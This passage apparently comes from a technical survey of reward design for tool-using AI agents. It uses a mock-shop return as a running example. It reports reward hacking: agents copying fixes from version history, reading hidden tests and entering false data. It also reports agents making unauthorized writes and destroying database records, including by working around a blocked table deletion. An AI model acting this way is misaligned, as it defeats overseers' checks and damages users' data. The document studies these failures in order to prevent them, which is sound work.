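Delivery dates have a similar rule, since an agent could otherwise type in an earlier date. In one rollout, an agent marked components as received before the supplier could have delivered them, apparently through bad planning. The verifier failed the rollout on several timing rules.

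This stops an agent from improving its score by entering false prices or dates, but someone has to identify every such field in advance. It also doesn't enforce business rules that the specification omits.

Rana and Ivanov's search for rollouts that beat the solver's optimum only partly tests for such gaps. It would catch a plan that seems impossibly good, but not an exploit that exactly matches the optimum. The agents in those rollouts were also being evaluated rather than trained, so they had no opportunity to learn from the verifier's mistakes.

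### Rewards written without the reference solution

A language model can write a verifier that is easy to exploit. *CUA-Gym* warns that if the same model also writes the reference solution, the reward tends to check the steps of that solution rather than whether the task was completed. For example, it might look for a file that the solution happened to create, so an agent could pass by creating an empty file with the same name.

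CUA-Gym therefore divides the work between two coding agents. The first writes two scripts, one to build the starting state and one to build the solved state. The second agent writes the reward function from the task description. This second agent runs in a separate process and can't open the first agent's scripts or working folder, but it can inspect both states through an interface.

The pipeline then tests the reward function on both states. The starting state has to score 0 and the solved state has to score 1. A scan also rejects code that awards points without checking anything, such as this invented example:

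```
# assume the refund went to the right card
score += 0.5
```

The scan looks for comments in place of checks, functions that always return success, and points awarded just because a file exists. It also rejects reward functions that call external programs, because an agent could fake their output. If a task fails any of these tests, the two agents revise their work, for up to five rounds in total.

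These measures stop empty checks and make it harder for the reward to copy the solution's procedure. They don't stop a real check that is too loose. For Mei's return, a reward function could test this:

```
order["status"] != "delivered"
```

Her order starts as "delivered" and ends as "return requested", so the starting state scores 0, the solved state scores 1, and the scan finds nothing wrong. But filing the exchange instead would also pass. The second agent sees the solved state, so it can still copy an incidental detail from it. CUA-Gym acknowledges that loose checks and misleading signs of success can remain.

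CUA-Gym presents its training runs as evidence that its rewards are sound. It reports that the runs improved steadily, without the collapse or the growing gap between reward and real success that exploitable rewards often cause. The larger runs also raised scores on separate benchmarks. These results make widespread exploitation less likely, but they reflect the whole pipeline and don't isolate the effect of the barrier between the two agents.

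### Keeping the answer and the verifier out of reach

Unlike an agent that can only call a shop's tools, an agent that can run commands on the same machine as the verifier might open the answer key and edit the verifier. The verifier and its files therefore have to be somewhere the agent can't write, and the answer key somewhere it can't read.

Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-Bench Pro task in which an agent had copied the official fix from the version history. The repair removed the fix from the history and blocked network access. Changing the instructions or the grader wouldn't have helped, because the fix would still have been on the machine. Just before grading, the repaired task also restores the original test files and deletes any test code the agent has added, so tampering with the tests has no effect.

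Blocking one route to an answer can leave another open. In a second task, the team removed the protected material from the version history and confirmed that the recorded command no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the team deleted that copy, new attempts by two models produced one legitimate pass, and none reached the material.

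New attempts after an exploit is blocked also show whether the task is still solvable. In a robotics task, three models had downloaded a ready-made description of the robot from different places online. Each model then got three new attempts with the network blocked. Only one of the nine attempts passed, and it was a legitimate solution by Claude Fable 5.

Isolation stops an agent from reading the answer or changing the verifier, but the agent must still be able to write to the database and send messages. It could therefore enter a false price, and the Gaia2 agent overwhelmed the judge with just an ordinary message.

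## Harmful changes alongside a completed task

An agent can also do exactly what the customer asked but damage something else. Suppose Mei Davis has a second order, for a desk lamp, that is still pending. The agent correctly files the return of her water bottle, then cancels the lamp order because she mentioned being in debt.

The state check fails this rollout because the lamp's order should still have the status "pending". But a verifier that tested only the three assertions about order #W2890441 would pass it, since all three hold. τ²-bench's action matching would also pass it, because the correct return call appears in the trajectory.

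### Unwanted, unauthorized and harmful changes

A side effect is a change that the task did not call for. To detect one, a verifier has to compare the changes the agent made with a set of permitted changes:

side effects = changes made \ changes permitted

The backslash means "except for". In Mei's task, the permitted set contains only the return of the bottle for a refund to her credit card, so cancelling the lamp is a side effect. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, uses two terms from software specification. The postcondition covers the changes that must happen, and the frame condition covers everything that must stay the same.

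A change outside the permitted set is unauthorized, even if it is wanted or harmless. Mei might be glad to be rid of the lamp, but the cancellation was still unauthorized. If she does want the lamp, the harm depends on whether she can reorder it at the same price or it has sold out. The return is authorized, but it has a consequence she doesn't want, because she can no longer exchange her chair.

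The database is the same whether or not Mei wanted the lamp. A verifier can check directly whether a change was authorized, but it would need her preferences to determine whether the change was unwanted, and some information about later events to determine whether it was harmful.

### Side effects that leave no trace

Whole-state equality detects the cancelled lamp, but it misses any side effect that doesn't show in the final database, such as when the agent changes Mei's address and then restores it.

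The check can also miss messages. A real shop might email Mei as soon as the agent cancels her lamp, but a mock shop without a table for outgoing mail would not record that email. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Approved Actions* that an approved database update can leave behind a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, collects the lasting changes from an agent's action and makes them final only after comparing them with what the application approved. On 206 business tasks, it allowed every clean execution and blocked every incorrect change they tested. However, it can only compare effects inside the boundary it controls. The designer of a mock service can extend that boundary by storing each outgoing message as a row in the database.

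Disclosing private data doesn't change the database. An agent could look up another customer and tell Mei his address, and the final state would still be correct. Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks from Li and colleagues at Microsoft, therefore includes 30 tasks with a written requirement for the agent's final message. In some of them, the agent must not reveal a hotel's confidential classification. A language model judges whether the message meets the requirement. In the other 477 tasks, the final message doesn't affect the score.

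Finally, the database may not represent the effects of a harmful change. τ²-bench's airline tool never frees the seats of a cancelled booking, so checking the database cannot show whether a wrong cancellation let someone else take those seats.

### Tests for unintended changes

AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) tests for unintended changes to the data in its simulated apps. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The tests check the agent's answer and which tables changed. They also check that no existing request was deleted or edited, and that each new request matches a coworker's share.

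This approach accepts different correct end states, but it can miss harmful changes. The last test looks up requests by recipient, so two identical requests to one coworker count as one. Abrich repeated the last of the three requests in the reference solution. The coworker received two requests for the same money, and the run still passed the tests.

Abrich repeated the final write in 48 tasks, three from each of 16 templates. AppWorld counted the repeat as an additional write in five templates and not in the other 11. The tests rejected the duplicate in three of those five and accepted it in two, one of which adds songs to a queue. Adding one assertion to each of these two templates to count the new records was enough to reject all six duplicates and still pass the six correct runs.

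Three published training methods use these tests as their reward on a set of tasks that includes the work dinner. A rollout with the duplicate would get the same advantage as one without it, so training wouldn't discourage duplicates. We don't know whether agents pass this way in practice. In AppWorld's released baseline runs, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request repeated the call, but all 29 of those runs failed. Abrich chose the edits after reading the tests' code, and runs a company whose products include checks on automated actions. The six duplicates therefore show that the tests have a gap, but not how common such gaps are.

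A test for unintended changes also needs evidence that lasts until grading. In WorkArena, agents fill in forms in the business software ServiceNow, and a script in the web page sets a flag if they change a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. Abrich made 36 runs that filled in an extra field, and when the verifier was called once, after submission, it passed them all. Calling it after every field helped, but it still missed all eight runs in which the extra field was filled in last and was either a text field or a link to another record. Storing the flag outside the page fixed the problem.

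Thinkingbox uses a full state check and then lists the fields that differ. Across 12 models, Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts:

| Difference from the reference end state | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Wrong value in a field | 77.6% |
| Extra change | 43.3% |
| Missing change | 25.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one attempt can have several faults. No attempt with an extra change can pass this comparison, so the 43.3% corresponds to about 28% of all 121,680 attempts. That is a large share, but an extra change can be anything from a duplicate support ticket to a change in the wrong customer's record. The figures also don't show how often the extra change was the only fault.

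### Writes outside the permitted set

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) looks for the combination that opened this section, a completed task with an unauthorized change beside it. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with goal assertions and a separate list of the writes that the user has authorized. A program reads the agent's successful writes from the trajectory and computes the collateral damage, CD:

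CD = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

W is the set of writes the agent made, and A_explicit is the set the user authorized. A_implicit adds only the marking of an email as read when the agent also replies to it, forwards it or otherwise handles it. Any write in W that is in neither A_explicit nor A_implicit counts as collateral damage.

In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about an API timeout. The authorized changes include a reply to the client's email. Four of the eleven models sent the reply but also commented on a linked support ticket, so they met the goal and caused collateral damage.

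Another 45 tasks are ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails match. The agent should ask which one the user means, so the authorized set is empty and any write counts as damage.

Each model attempted each task once. The table separates the ambiguous tasks from the clear ones:

| Tasks | Runs | Runs with unauthorized writes | Runs that met the goal | Of those, with unauthorized writes |
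|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 495 | 192 (38.8%) | 495 | 192 (38.8%) |
| Clear | 1,716 | 145 (8.4%) | 1,477 | 60 (4.1%) |
| All | 2,211 | 337 (15.2%) | 1,972 | 252 (12.8%) |

Overall, 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorized write, but most of this comes from how the benchmark counts success. Ambiguous tasks have no goal assertions, so every run on one of them counts as successful, even if the agent forwarded the wrong email. The rate for clear tasks, 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%), is a better estimate of how often an agent completes its task and also makes an unauthorized write.

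DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized writes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. A score based on goals alone would rate them almost the same. Unauthorized writes were about twice as common when tasks involved linked records, such as a series of meetings or a customer email with its own ticket. Newer models may behave differently.

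*Task Success Is Not Enough* argues that a final-state metric would count these runs as successes. This is true of goal assertions, which ignore the ticket comment, but whole-state equality would count the runs as failures because the comment makes the final database differ from the reference end state. Whole-state equality would also work for the ambiguous tasks, since their reference end state would be the untouched starting state. The verifier would still have to ignore the wording of replies.

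Like Gaia2's verifier, SABench finds writes in the trajectory, so it also detects a write that the agent later reverses. But the formula compares sets, which hold each element only once. It therefore counts no collateral damage when an agent sends an authorized reply twice, though an equality check would detect the second reply. Abrich found the same gap in AppWorld.

### Who decides what is permitted

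In SABench, the task's author decides which writes are authorized. To test this boundary, three people judged 106 writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. In the other six cases, the program flagged writes that the majority considered authorized, so the boundary is somewhat strict. The remaining 28 writes had no clear majority, which suggests that permission is often unclear even to people.

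The share of runs with unauthorized writes falls from 15.2% to 13.3% under a looser boundary that lets the agent do anything to an object it already has permission to change. It falls to 7.6% if only writes visible to outsiders count. The large differences between models remain.

In customer service, the business also helps decide which changes are allowed. One Thinkingbox customer asks only for the status of a ticket about a missing parcel. The shop's policy requires the agent to put such a ticket on hold while the carrier investigates, so an agent that just answers the question fails. Under a rule that allows only what the user requested, the required update would be collateral damage. The permitted set for Mei's order therefore has to combine her wishes with the shop's policy, which may forbid a change she asks for or require one she never mentioned.

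### What decides the damage

Counting unauthorized writes doesn't measure harm. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) studied how much of the damage agents did was permanent. Small open models worked in the same invented shop, with live and test data, built on each of nine database engines (software that stores data, such as MySQL). Their tasks, such as freeing disk space quickly, each had a hidden hazard.

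One in every fifty live records was protected. After a loss, the team used whatever recovery the engine offers by default and counted the trials in which protected records stayed lost. These are the results for six of the engines:

| Engine | Loss before recovery | Permanent loss | Permanent loss of original records | The same with restricted rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
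| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |

Agents destroyed data at similar rates on all six database engines, but the engines differed in what they could restore. Cassandra automatically saves a copy before it deletes or empties a table. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes, and the recovery attempt came within seconds. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine, with permanent loss ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models.

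The drop from the third column to the fourth comes from the 215 trials, out of 392 with permanent loss, that lost only a backup copy of the orders table. In 154 of them, the user had told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. Those deletions were authorized but almost certainly unwanted, though they would do no harm until someone needed the backup.

Restricting the agent's rights worked where it blocked the command that caused the loss. On Valkey, most losses came from commands that wipe a whole database, and withholding those commands reduced the loss of original records to zero. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the agent could still delete individual rows. When the engine blocked an attempt to empty or delete a table, some agents deleted its rows with their next command.

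Backups were more reliable. In a separate test that applied 22 scripted mistakes to four engines, the vendors' minimum backup setup undid every loss of protected records. The agent's report is a poor guide to what needs restoring, since at least 20% of the damaging trials ended without a usable one, mostly because the agent ran out of turns.

The exact rates depend on the setup. The models were small, and the team had cleared a log that a real MySQL server might use to recover more data. But the main result, that the same mistaken command can do minor harm on one system and severe harm on another, follows from how the engines work, so it should hold for stronger agents too.

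This difference isn't visible in a mock service, because the trainer resets the database after every rollout, which makes every deletion equally easy to reverse. The reward's measure of severity therefore has to come from somewhere else.

### Vetoes and weighted penalties

The simplest way to punish side effects is a veto. Thinkingbox multiplies all its checks together, so a single extra record reduces the reward to 0. A weighted reward instead subtracts a penalty for each side effect:

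R = G − (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

G is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, and each λ is the weight of one side effect.

The weights could reflect how easy a change is to reverse. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label every tool in their simulated office by its effect. A "write", such as moving a meeting, can be corrected later. A "destructive" call deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email is destructive even though it only adds a row to the mailbox, because the recipients have read it. Kovalenko and Redchych use the labels to set rules of conduct, but the same labels could set penalties. A fixed label per tool is still crude. In the database study, deleting a table is reversible on Cassandra but permanent on MySQL without a backup.

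Existing weights are often cruder. *IACM-RL* (2026), a method for training agents whose users change their minds, subtracts 0.5 points from the reward for each redundant tool call, whether the call is an unnecessary lookup or an unnecessary refund. Completing the whole chain of calls earns 4 points.

The size of the penalty can change what GRPO teaches. Suppose that two of eight rollouts return Mei's bottle and nothing else, two return it but cause a side effect, and four do nothing. The advantages are:

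| Rollouts | Veto | Penalty of 0.25 | Penalty of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with the return only | +1.73 | +1.26 | +1.61 |
| 2 with the return and a side effect | −0.58 | +0.70 | −1.15 |
| 4 that do nothing | −0.58 | −0.98 | −0.23 |

With the small penalty, training still reinforces the rollouts with the side effect. This may be acceptable for a stray note on a ticket, but not for a cancelled order. The veto discourages the side effect exactly as much as it discourages doing nothing. Under the veto, an agent that has already failed also receives no further penalty for causing more damage.

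The large penalty gives damage a lower reward than inaction, but it can teach the agent not to act. Suppose the agent hasn't yet learned to file the return without the side effect, so four rollouts cause it and four do nothing. With a penalty of 1.5, each rollout that does nothing gets an advantage of +1.00. With the veto, all eight rewards are 0, so the group provides no training signal.

If an attempt completes the task with probability p and causes a side effect with penalty λ with probability s, its average reward is p − λs. Doing nothing scores 0 on a task that requires a write, so it scores higher on average than an attempt when λ exceeds p/s. For p = 0.3 and s = 0.2, this threshold is 1.5. A veto, which sets the reward to 0 when there is a side effect, never makes doing nothing the better choice on such a task, because no attempt can score below 0.

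GRPO also weakens the effect of the severity weights. If a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them. In the group of four damaging and four idle rollouts, a penalty of 10 gives the same advantages as a penalty of 1.5. Careful severity weights therefore matter only in groups with more than two different rewards, or in training that skips the division.

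Penalizing all irreversible changes would also be a mistake, because some of them are correct. Kovalenko and Redchych cite earlier safety research on penalizing an agent for making states unreachable. In Mei's case, such a penalty would count against the correct return, because the return makes the exchange impossible. The penalty should apply only to changes outside the permitted set.

A sensible compromise is to give a reward of 0 for any unauthorized change, even if the agent completed the task, and a negative reward only if the change can't be reversed. The training set then needs plenty of tasks that require changing the database, so that an agent can't do well by avoiding changes.

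On 115 SABench tasks, telling three models to stop and ask before risky writes reduced the share of runs with unauthorized writes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the share that met the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points. That drop would probably be smaller in real use, because SABench ends the run when the agent asks a question, while a real user could approve the write. Across the main runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorized writes but had the highest rate of unnecessary questions on clear tasks, at 17.3%.

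There is also evidence that small models easily learn not to act. Kovalenko and Redchych trained one on public examples of tool use that included many refusals, and its accuracy on one part of the Berkeley leaderboard fell from 88.0% to 31.4% because it had stopped calling tools. Removing those examples brought accuracy back to 84.8%. They trained the model on examples rather than rewards. The problem showed up only on the outside benchmark, not in their tests on their own tasks.

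## Credit for partly completed tasks

Suppose Mei Davis asks the agent to return the water bottle, send her pending lamp order to a new address, and save that address in her profile. The agent files the return and changes the lamp order but doesn't update her profile. The final database therefore differs from the reference end state, and r_action is 0, the same score an agent would get for sending only empty messages.

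Agents fairly often complete only part of a task. Of the 36 shop failures that Yao and colleagues traced to the GPT-4o agent, 19% involved requests with several parts that the agent only partly resolved. In one, a customer wanted to correct the address on every order, and the agent stopped after checking one order.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

Suppose the trainer runs Mei's task eight times. Three rollouts complete two of the three parts, and five do nothing. No rollout finishes the task, so every reward is 0. Every advantage is therefore also 0, and the agent learns nothing from the group. If the three better rollouts got 0.67 each, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.32. Those three rollouts would each have an advantage of +1.29, and the idle ones would each have −0.77.

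Such groups are common. Wang and colleagues' models never solved roughly one in four training tasks, so a reward of only 0 or 1 would have provided no signal on those tasks at any point in training. Partial credit can't fix all of these tasks, because defects prevent some of them from being completed.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained agents on shop tasks with tools designed to fail sometimes. Without partial credit, every rollout received the same reward on 38% of their training tasks. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) ran four rollouts on each of 4,000 tasks on generated websites. The four rewards differed on 174 tasks with binary scoring and on 767 with credit for intermediate steps. Even with that credit, about 81% of the tasks had identical rewards and so provided no signal.

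### Scoring the same rollout

The simplest graded reward is the share of state assertions that hold at the end:

Φ = assertions that hold / all assertions

For Mei's task, with one assertion for each part, Φ is 2/3. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts only assertions that fail in the starting state. Otherwise, an agent could earn credit for doing nothing, because an assertion such as "no other order has changed" holds from the start. But such assertions also detect side effects, so without them a failed rollout that damages another record can get as much partial credit as one that causes no such damage.

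Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, introduced a more detailed method for a simulated phone assistant. The task's author lists milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. Some milestones have to come before others. A program compares each milestone with the records of every turn and gives each pair a similarity from 0 to 1. It then finds the matching with the highest average similarity that respects the required order:

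score = (sum of the m milestone similarities / m) × (1 if no minefield occurred, otherwise 0)

In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are to turn the service on, search for the contact, call the messaging tool, and have the right message in the database. An agent that completes only the first two gets 2/4 = 0.5. In another task, the agent has no way to find out the current time, so any call to the tool that calculates time differences counts as a minefield. GPT-4 scored 0 because it made up a time and called the tool.

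Wang and colleagues use a judge that gives a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one, and 0 otherwise. A tool call in the wrong format ends the rollout with a reward of −1.

EnvFactory's reward combines the agent's calls with the final state:

R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

R_traj measures how well the agent's calls match the reference calls, R_state compares the final databases, and P_length penalizes unnecessarily long sequences of calls. The trainer sets the weights α and γ. Xu and colleagues combine R_traj and R_state because they think neither is enough alone.

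Chen and colleagues give a failed rollout a reward of 0.3 times the share of required actions it matched. A successful rollout receives up to 1, with deductions for length and repetition.

The table shows how these rules score Mei's task, assuming that the reference has three reads and three writes, only the writes count as milestones or required actions, and there are no deductions. For EnvFactory, α is 0.5, R_traj is the share of reference calls made, and R_state is 1 only if the databases are identical.

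| Reward | Three reads, no writes | Two of three parts | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of assertions | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| ToolSandbox | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Agent World Model | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| EnvFactory | 0.25 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Bench2Robust | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |

### The case against partial credit

A partly correct result can be worse for the customer than no result. Suppose the agent returns the right item from the right order but sends the refund to the wrong card. Two of the three fields are correct, so scoring by field would give 0.67. But the shop has no tool for reversing a return, so Mei would have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

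ToolSandbox gives no credit for a record in which any field has zero similarity to the target, because it takes the geometric mean of the fields' similarities. If two fields match but the card is wrong, the score is (1 × 1 × 0)^(1/3) = 0. Across milestones, however, it uses an ordinary average. If a customer wants to replace a flight, an agent that cancels the old one but never books the new one leaves the customer with no flight and still gets half the credit.

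Partial credit can also reward an agent for stopping early. Suppose an agent has finished two of a task's three parts and could attempt the third. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and the agent loses all its credit if it makes a mistake. Stopping earns 0.67 and trying earns q on average, so the agent should try only if q is above 0.67. If partial work earned 0.1, trying would be better whenever q was above 0.1.

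Agents learn to collect credit for steps that don't finish the task. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) tested a fixed rule that gave credit for individual steps in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. After 60 rounds of training, the agent succeeded in 11.7% of validation games, compared with 32.0% for plain GRPO, and it spent more steps on idle actions such as looking around. When a separate decision model assigned the credit instead, success rose to 71.1%. Each figure comes from one training run, but the differences are large and suggest that the problem was the fixed rule rather than step-by-step credit in general.

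Credit for matching tool calls has a similar weakness. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) points out that a reward for covering the reference calls encourages extra calls, since each one is another chance to match. The paper therefore adds a penalty for inefficiency. Removing that penalty lowered the combined result on three benchmarks by about nine points.

The weights are also arbitrary. If the author of Mei's task added a milestone for reading the lamp order, the score for her two-part rollout would rise from 0.67 to 0.75, and an agent that only read that order would get 0.25. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a ToolSandbox score above 0.55 as a success, so Mei's rollout would count as a success even though her profile still has the wrong address.

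### Gates and small rewards

One reply is to withdraw partial credit when the agent does something unacceptable, as ToolSandbox does with its minefields. ERP-Bench does this too. Rana and Ivanov give 25 of the benchmark's 100 points for meeting the constraints, 60 for reaching the best possible plan and 15 for linking new records to the orders they serve. An agent that breaks any explicit constraint loses the other 75 points and keeps only part of the 25. A few kinds of structural violation reduce the whole score to 0.

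A gate only covers the mistakes its author listed, and it can favour agents that do little. In the ToolSandbox tasks that lack a necessary tool, the small model Mistral-7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although GPT-4o had a much higher overall average (73.0 versus 29.8). Mistral-7B often failed to recognize when to call a tool, so it triggered fewer minefields. Lu and colleagues call its high score a side effect. Gates also make it riskier to attempt the last part of a task, so it makes sense to combine them with small partial rewards.

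To see what a small reward does in GRPO, suppose one of eight rollouts completes Mei's task, three complete two parts, and four do nothing:

| Rollouts | Advantage if partial work earns 0 | If it earns 0.1 | If it earns 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with all three parts | +2.65 | +2.62 | +1.61 |
| 3 with two parts | −0.38 | −0.20 | +0.75 |
| 4 that do nothing | −0.38 | −0.51 | −0.96 |

If the incomplete rollouts receive a reward of 0.67, training reinforces them even though the group contains a complete one. If they receive 0.1, training discourages them, but less than it discourages doing nothing.

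This protection disappears when no rollout succeeds. In the group with three partial rollouts and five idle ones, rewards of 0.1 and 0.67 give the same advantages, +1.29 for the partial rollouts and −0.77 for the idle ones, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the partial result is a refund to the wrong card, training reinforces it as strongly with a reward of 0.1 as with 0.67. Without the division, the advantage of the partial rollouts would be about +0.06 with a reward of 0.1 and +0.42 with 0.67.

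### Binary and graded rewards in experiments

Getting a training signal from more groups doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. In the most careful comparison, Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 90 AppWorld tasks, with three runs per method. They compared plain GRPO, using a reward of 0 or 1, with two methods that use the share of assertions passed.

The simpler method, GRPO-Φ, gives each rollout the score R + 0.5 × Φ, where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A success scores 1.5 and a failure less than 0.5, so a partly completed task always scores lower than a completed one. Mei's two-part rollout would get 0.33.

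ProCredit uses the same score but also gives credit to individual turns. It reruns the assertions after every turn and rewards the turn with half the change in Φ. Each turn then gets extra credit based on how the total reward from that turn onward compares with the average over all turns in the group. In Mei's rollout, this total is 0.33 for each turn up to and including the one in which the agent files the return, and 0.17 for each later turn through the one in which it changes the lamp order. The total is zero for the turn in which the agent says goodbye too early, so that turn gets the least credit.

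These are the average percentages of test tasks completed. The "challenge" tasks include apps that the agents had not seen in training:

| Method | Normal, 4B | Normal, 9B | Normal, 35B | Challenge, 4B | Challenge, 9B | Challenge, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| GRPO-Φ | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 63.9 | 68.1 |

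Adding partial credit to the final score changed the results by −1.7 to +2.0 points, which is within the variation between runs. Giving the credit to the turns that earned it improved on GRPO by 1.4 to 6.5 points. The smallest gain, for the 35B model on the challenge tasks, is also within that variation. ProCredit also beat GRPO on ToolSandbox at all three model sizes, but the test had only 21 tasks and each gain amounted to less than one task.

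The details of the training method can matter more than the reward. GiGPO, another method in the comparison, used the same progress rewards but completed only 57.0% of normal tasks at 35B, 18 percentage points fewer than GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a discount on later rewards. In their tests, discounting shortened rollouts, and the model no longer completed the hard tasks.

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) reports that graded rewards at first gave worse results than a reward for the outcome alone. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on the airline tasks in τ-bench and tested it on those in τ²-bench. Their graded reward gave 1 for a call that exactly matched a reference action, at least 0.5 for a partial match, 0.3 for a read and 0.1 for any other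 write. The model passed 58% of test rollouts before training, 54% after training with the graded reward and 68% after training with the outcome reward.

The team then examined 5,952 rollouts and found that reads were equally common in passing and failing ones. They reduced the reward for reads to 0 and changed the reward for writes outside the reference to −0.1. The pass rate rose to 69.5%. This is only three more passes in 200 rollouts than with the binary outcome reward, so it shows that the change undid the harm from the earlier reward, but not that the new reward is better than the binary one.

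Even the 14-point drop is weak evidence about partial credit, because the two runs used different learning rates and the team attributes 70% of the gap to that. Plain GRPO with the outcome reward also reached only 54%, so changing the training method made as large a difference as changing the reward.

Results for agents that operate screens are more favourable to partial credit. When *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) removed partial credit for checklist items, the average score over eight benchmarks fell from 53.4 to 51.2, although three of the eight improved. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) found that removing the progress reward from failed rollouts caused the largest drop in performance of any change it tested. Adding a progress reward to successful rollouts also hurt performance. This supports using partial credit mainly to rank failures.

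Xu and colleagues tried five values of α, which balances state against trajectory in EnvFactory's reward, and got the best accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard, 41.38%, at 0.5. Accuracy was lower when the reward used only the state or only the trajectory. But changing α also changes how much credit the agent gets for reads, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit.

### Success in every trial

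Partial credit raises the score of a near miss, while pass^k lowers the score of an agent that succeeds only some of the time. Yao and colleagues define it as the chance that an agent passes a task in all k of k independent trials, averaged over tasks. If the agent passed c of n recorded trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, so the formula gives the share of those choices that contain only passes. For an agent that passed six of eight trials, pass^1 is 6/8 = 0.75, pass^2 is 15/28 ≈ 0.54, pass^4 is 15/70 ≈ 0.21, and pass^8 is 0. By contrast, pass@k requires only one success in k trials. It suits problems where someone can pick out the correct answer afterwards, but not customer service, where the customer gets the result of a single attempt, even if it sends a refund to the wrong card.

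If GPT-4o had the same 61% chance of passing every shop task, its pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. It was just under 25%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

Partial credit can't reveal this. The following invented agents all average 0.67 on tasks with three parts:

| Agent | Average partial credit | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes two of the three parts | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
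| Completes everything in two-thirds of attempts at each task, and nothing in the rest | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Always completes everything on two-thirds of the tasks, and nothing on the rest | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A business could safely give the last agent the tasks it masters and send the rest to people, but it couldn't do that with the first two agents.

Using pass^k as a training reward would worsen the shortage of signal. If an agent passes a task with probability p, its pass^4 is p⁴, which has derivative 4p³. The derivative is about 2.9 at p = 0.9 but only 0.06 at p = 0.25, so training would favor tasks the agent had almost mastered over hard ones.

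A trainer can instead use graded rewards in training and a strict test afterwards. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with AppWorld. A rollout that passes three of four checks earns 0.75 in training but counts as a failure in the evaluation.

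## Combining state checks with model judges

A verifier has to establish what the agent did before it can assign a reward, whether binary or graded. A state check can't show whether an agent explained Mei Davis's choices properly, and a model judge reading the conversation may accept an agent's false claim that it filed her return. Many designers therefore use both, and have to decide which result to use when they disagree.

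Suppose an agent tells Mei that it has filed her return but never files it. The state check correctly fails this rollout, while a judge that relies on the conversation would pass it. Suppose another agent exchanges her chair for one of two equally cheap chairs, but the answer key contains the other one. The state check wrongly fails this rollout, while a judge could pass it because the agent did what she asked. A judge that can overrule the state check might correctly pass the chair exchange, but it might also pass the unfiled return. If the judge can't overrule the state check, both rollouts fail.

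It is also possible to grade without a judge. A model writes a program for each task in advance, and the program alone decides.

### A judge that weighs the database comparison

In Agent World Model, GPT-5 makes the final judgment, using the output of a function that compares the two databases as evidence. In one task, the agent must add the song "Blinding Lights" to a playlist called "Driving Vibes". The function lists the playlist's tracks in both databases and reports whether the song is new, but it doesn't return a verdict. The judge's prompt requires confirmation from the database for a task to count as completed, but it also includes a warning that the function's report may be wrong and an instruction not to rely on it fully.

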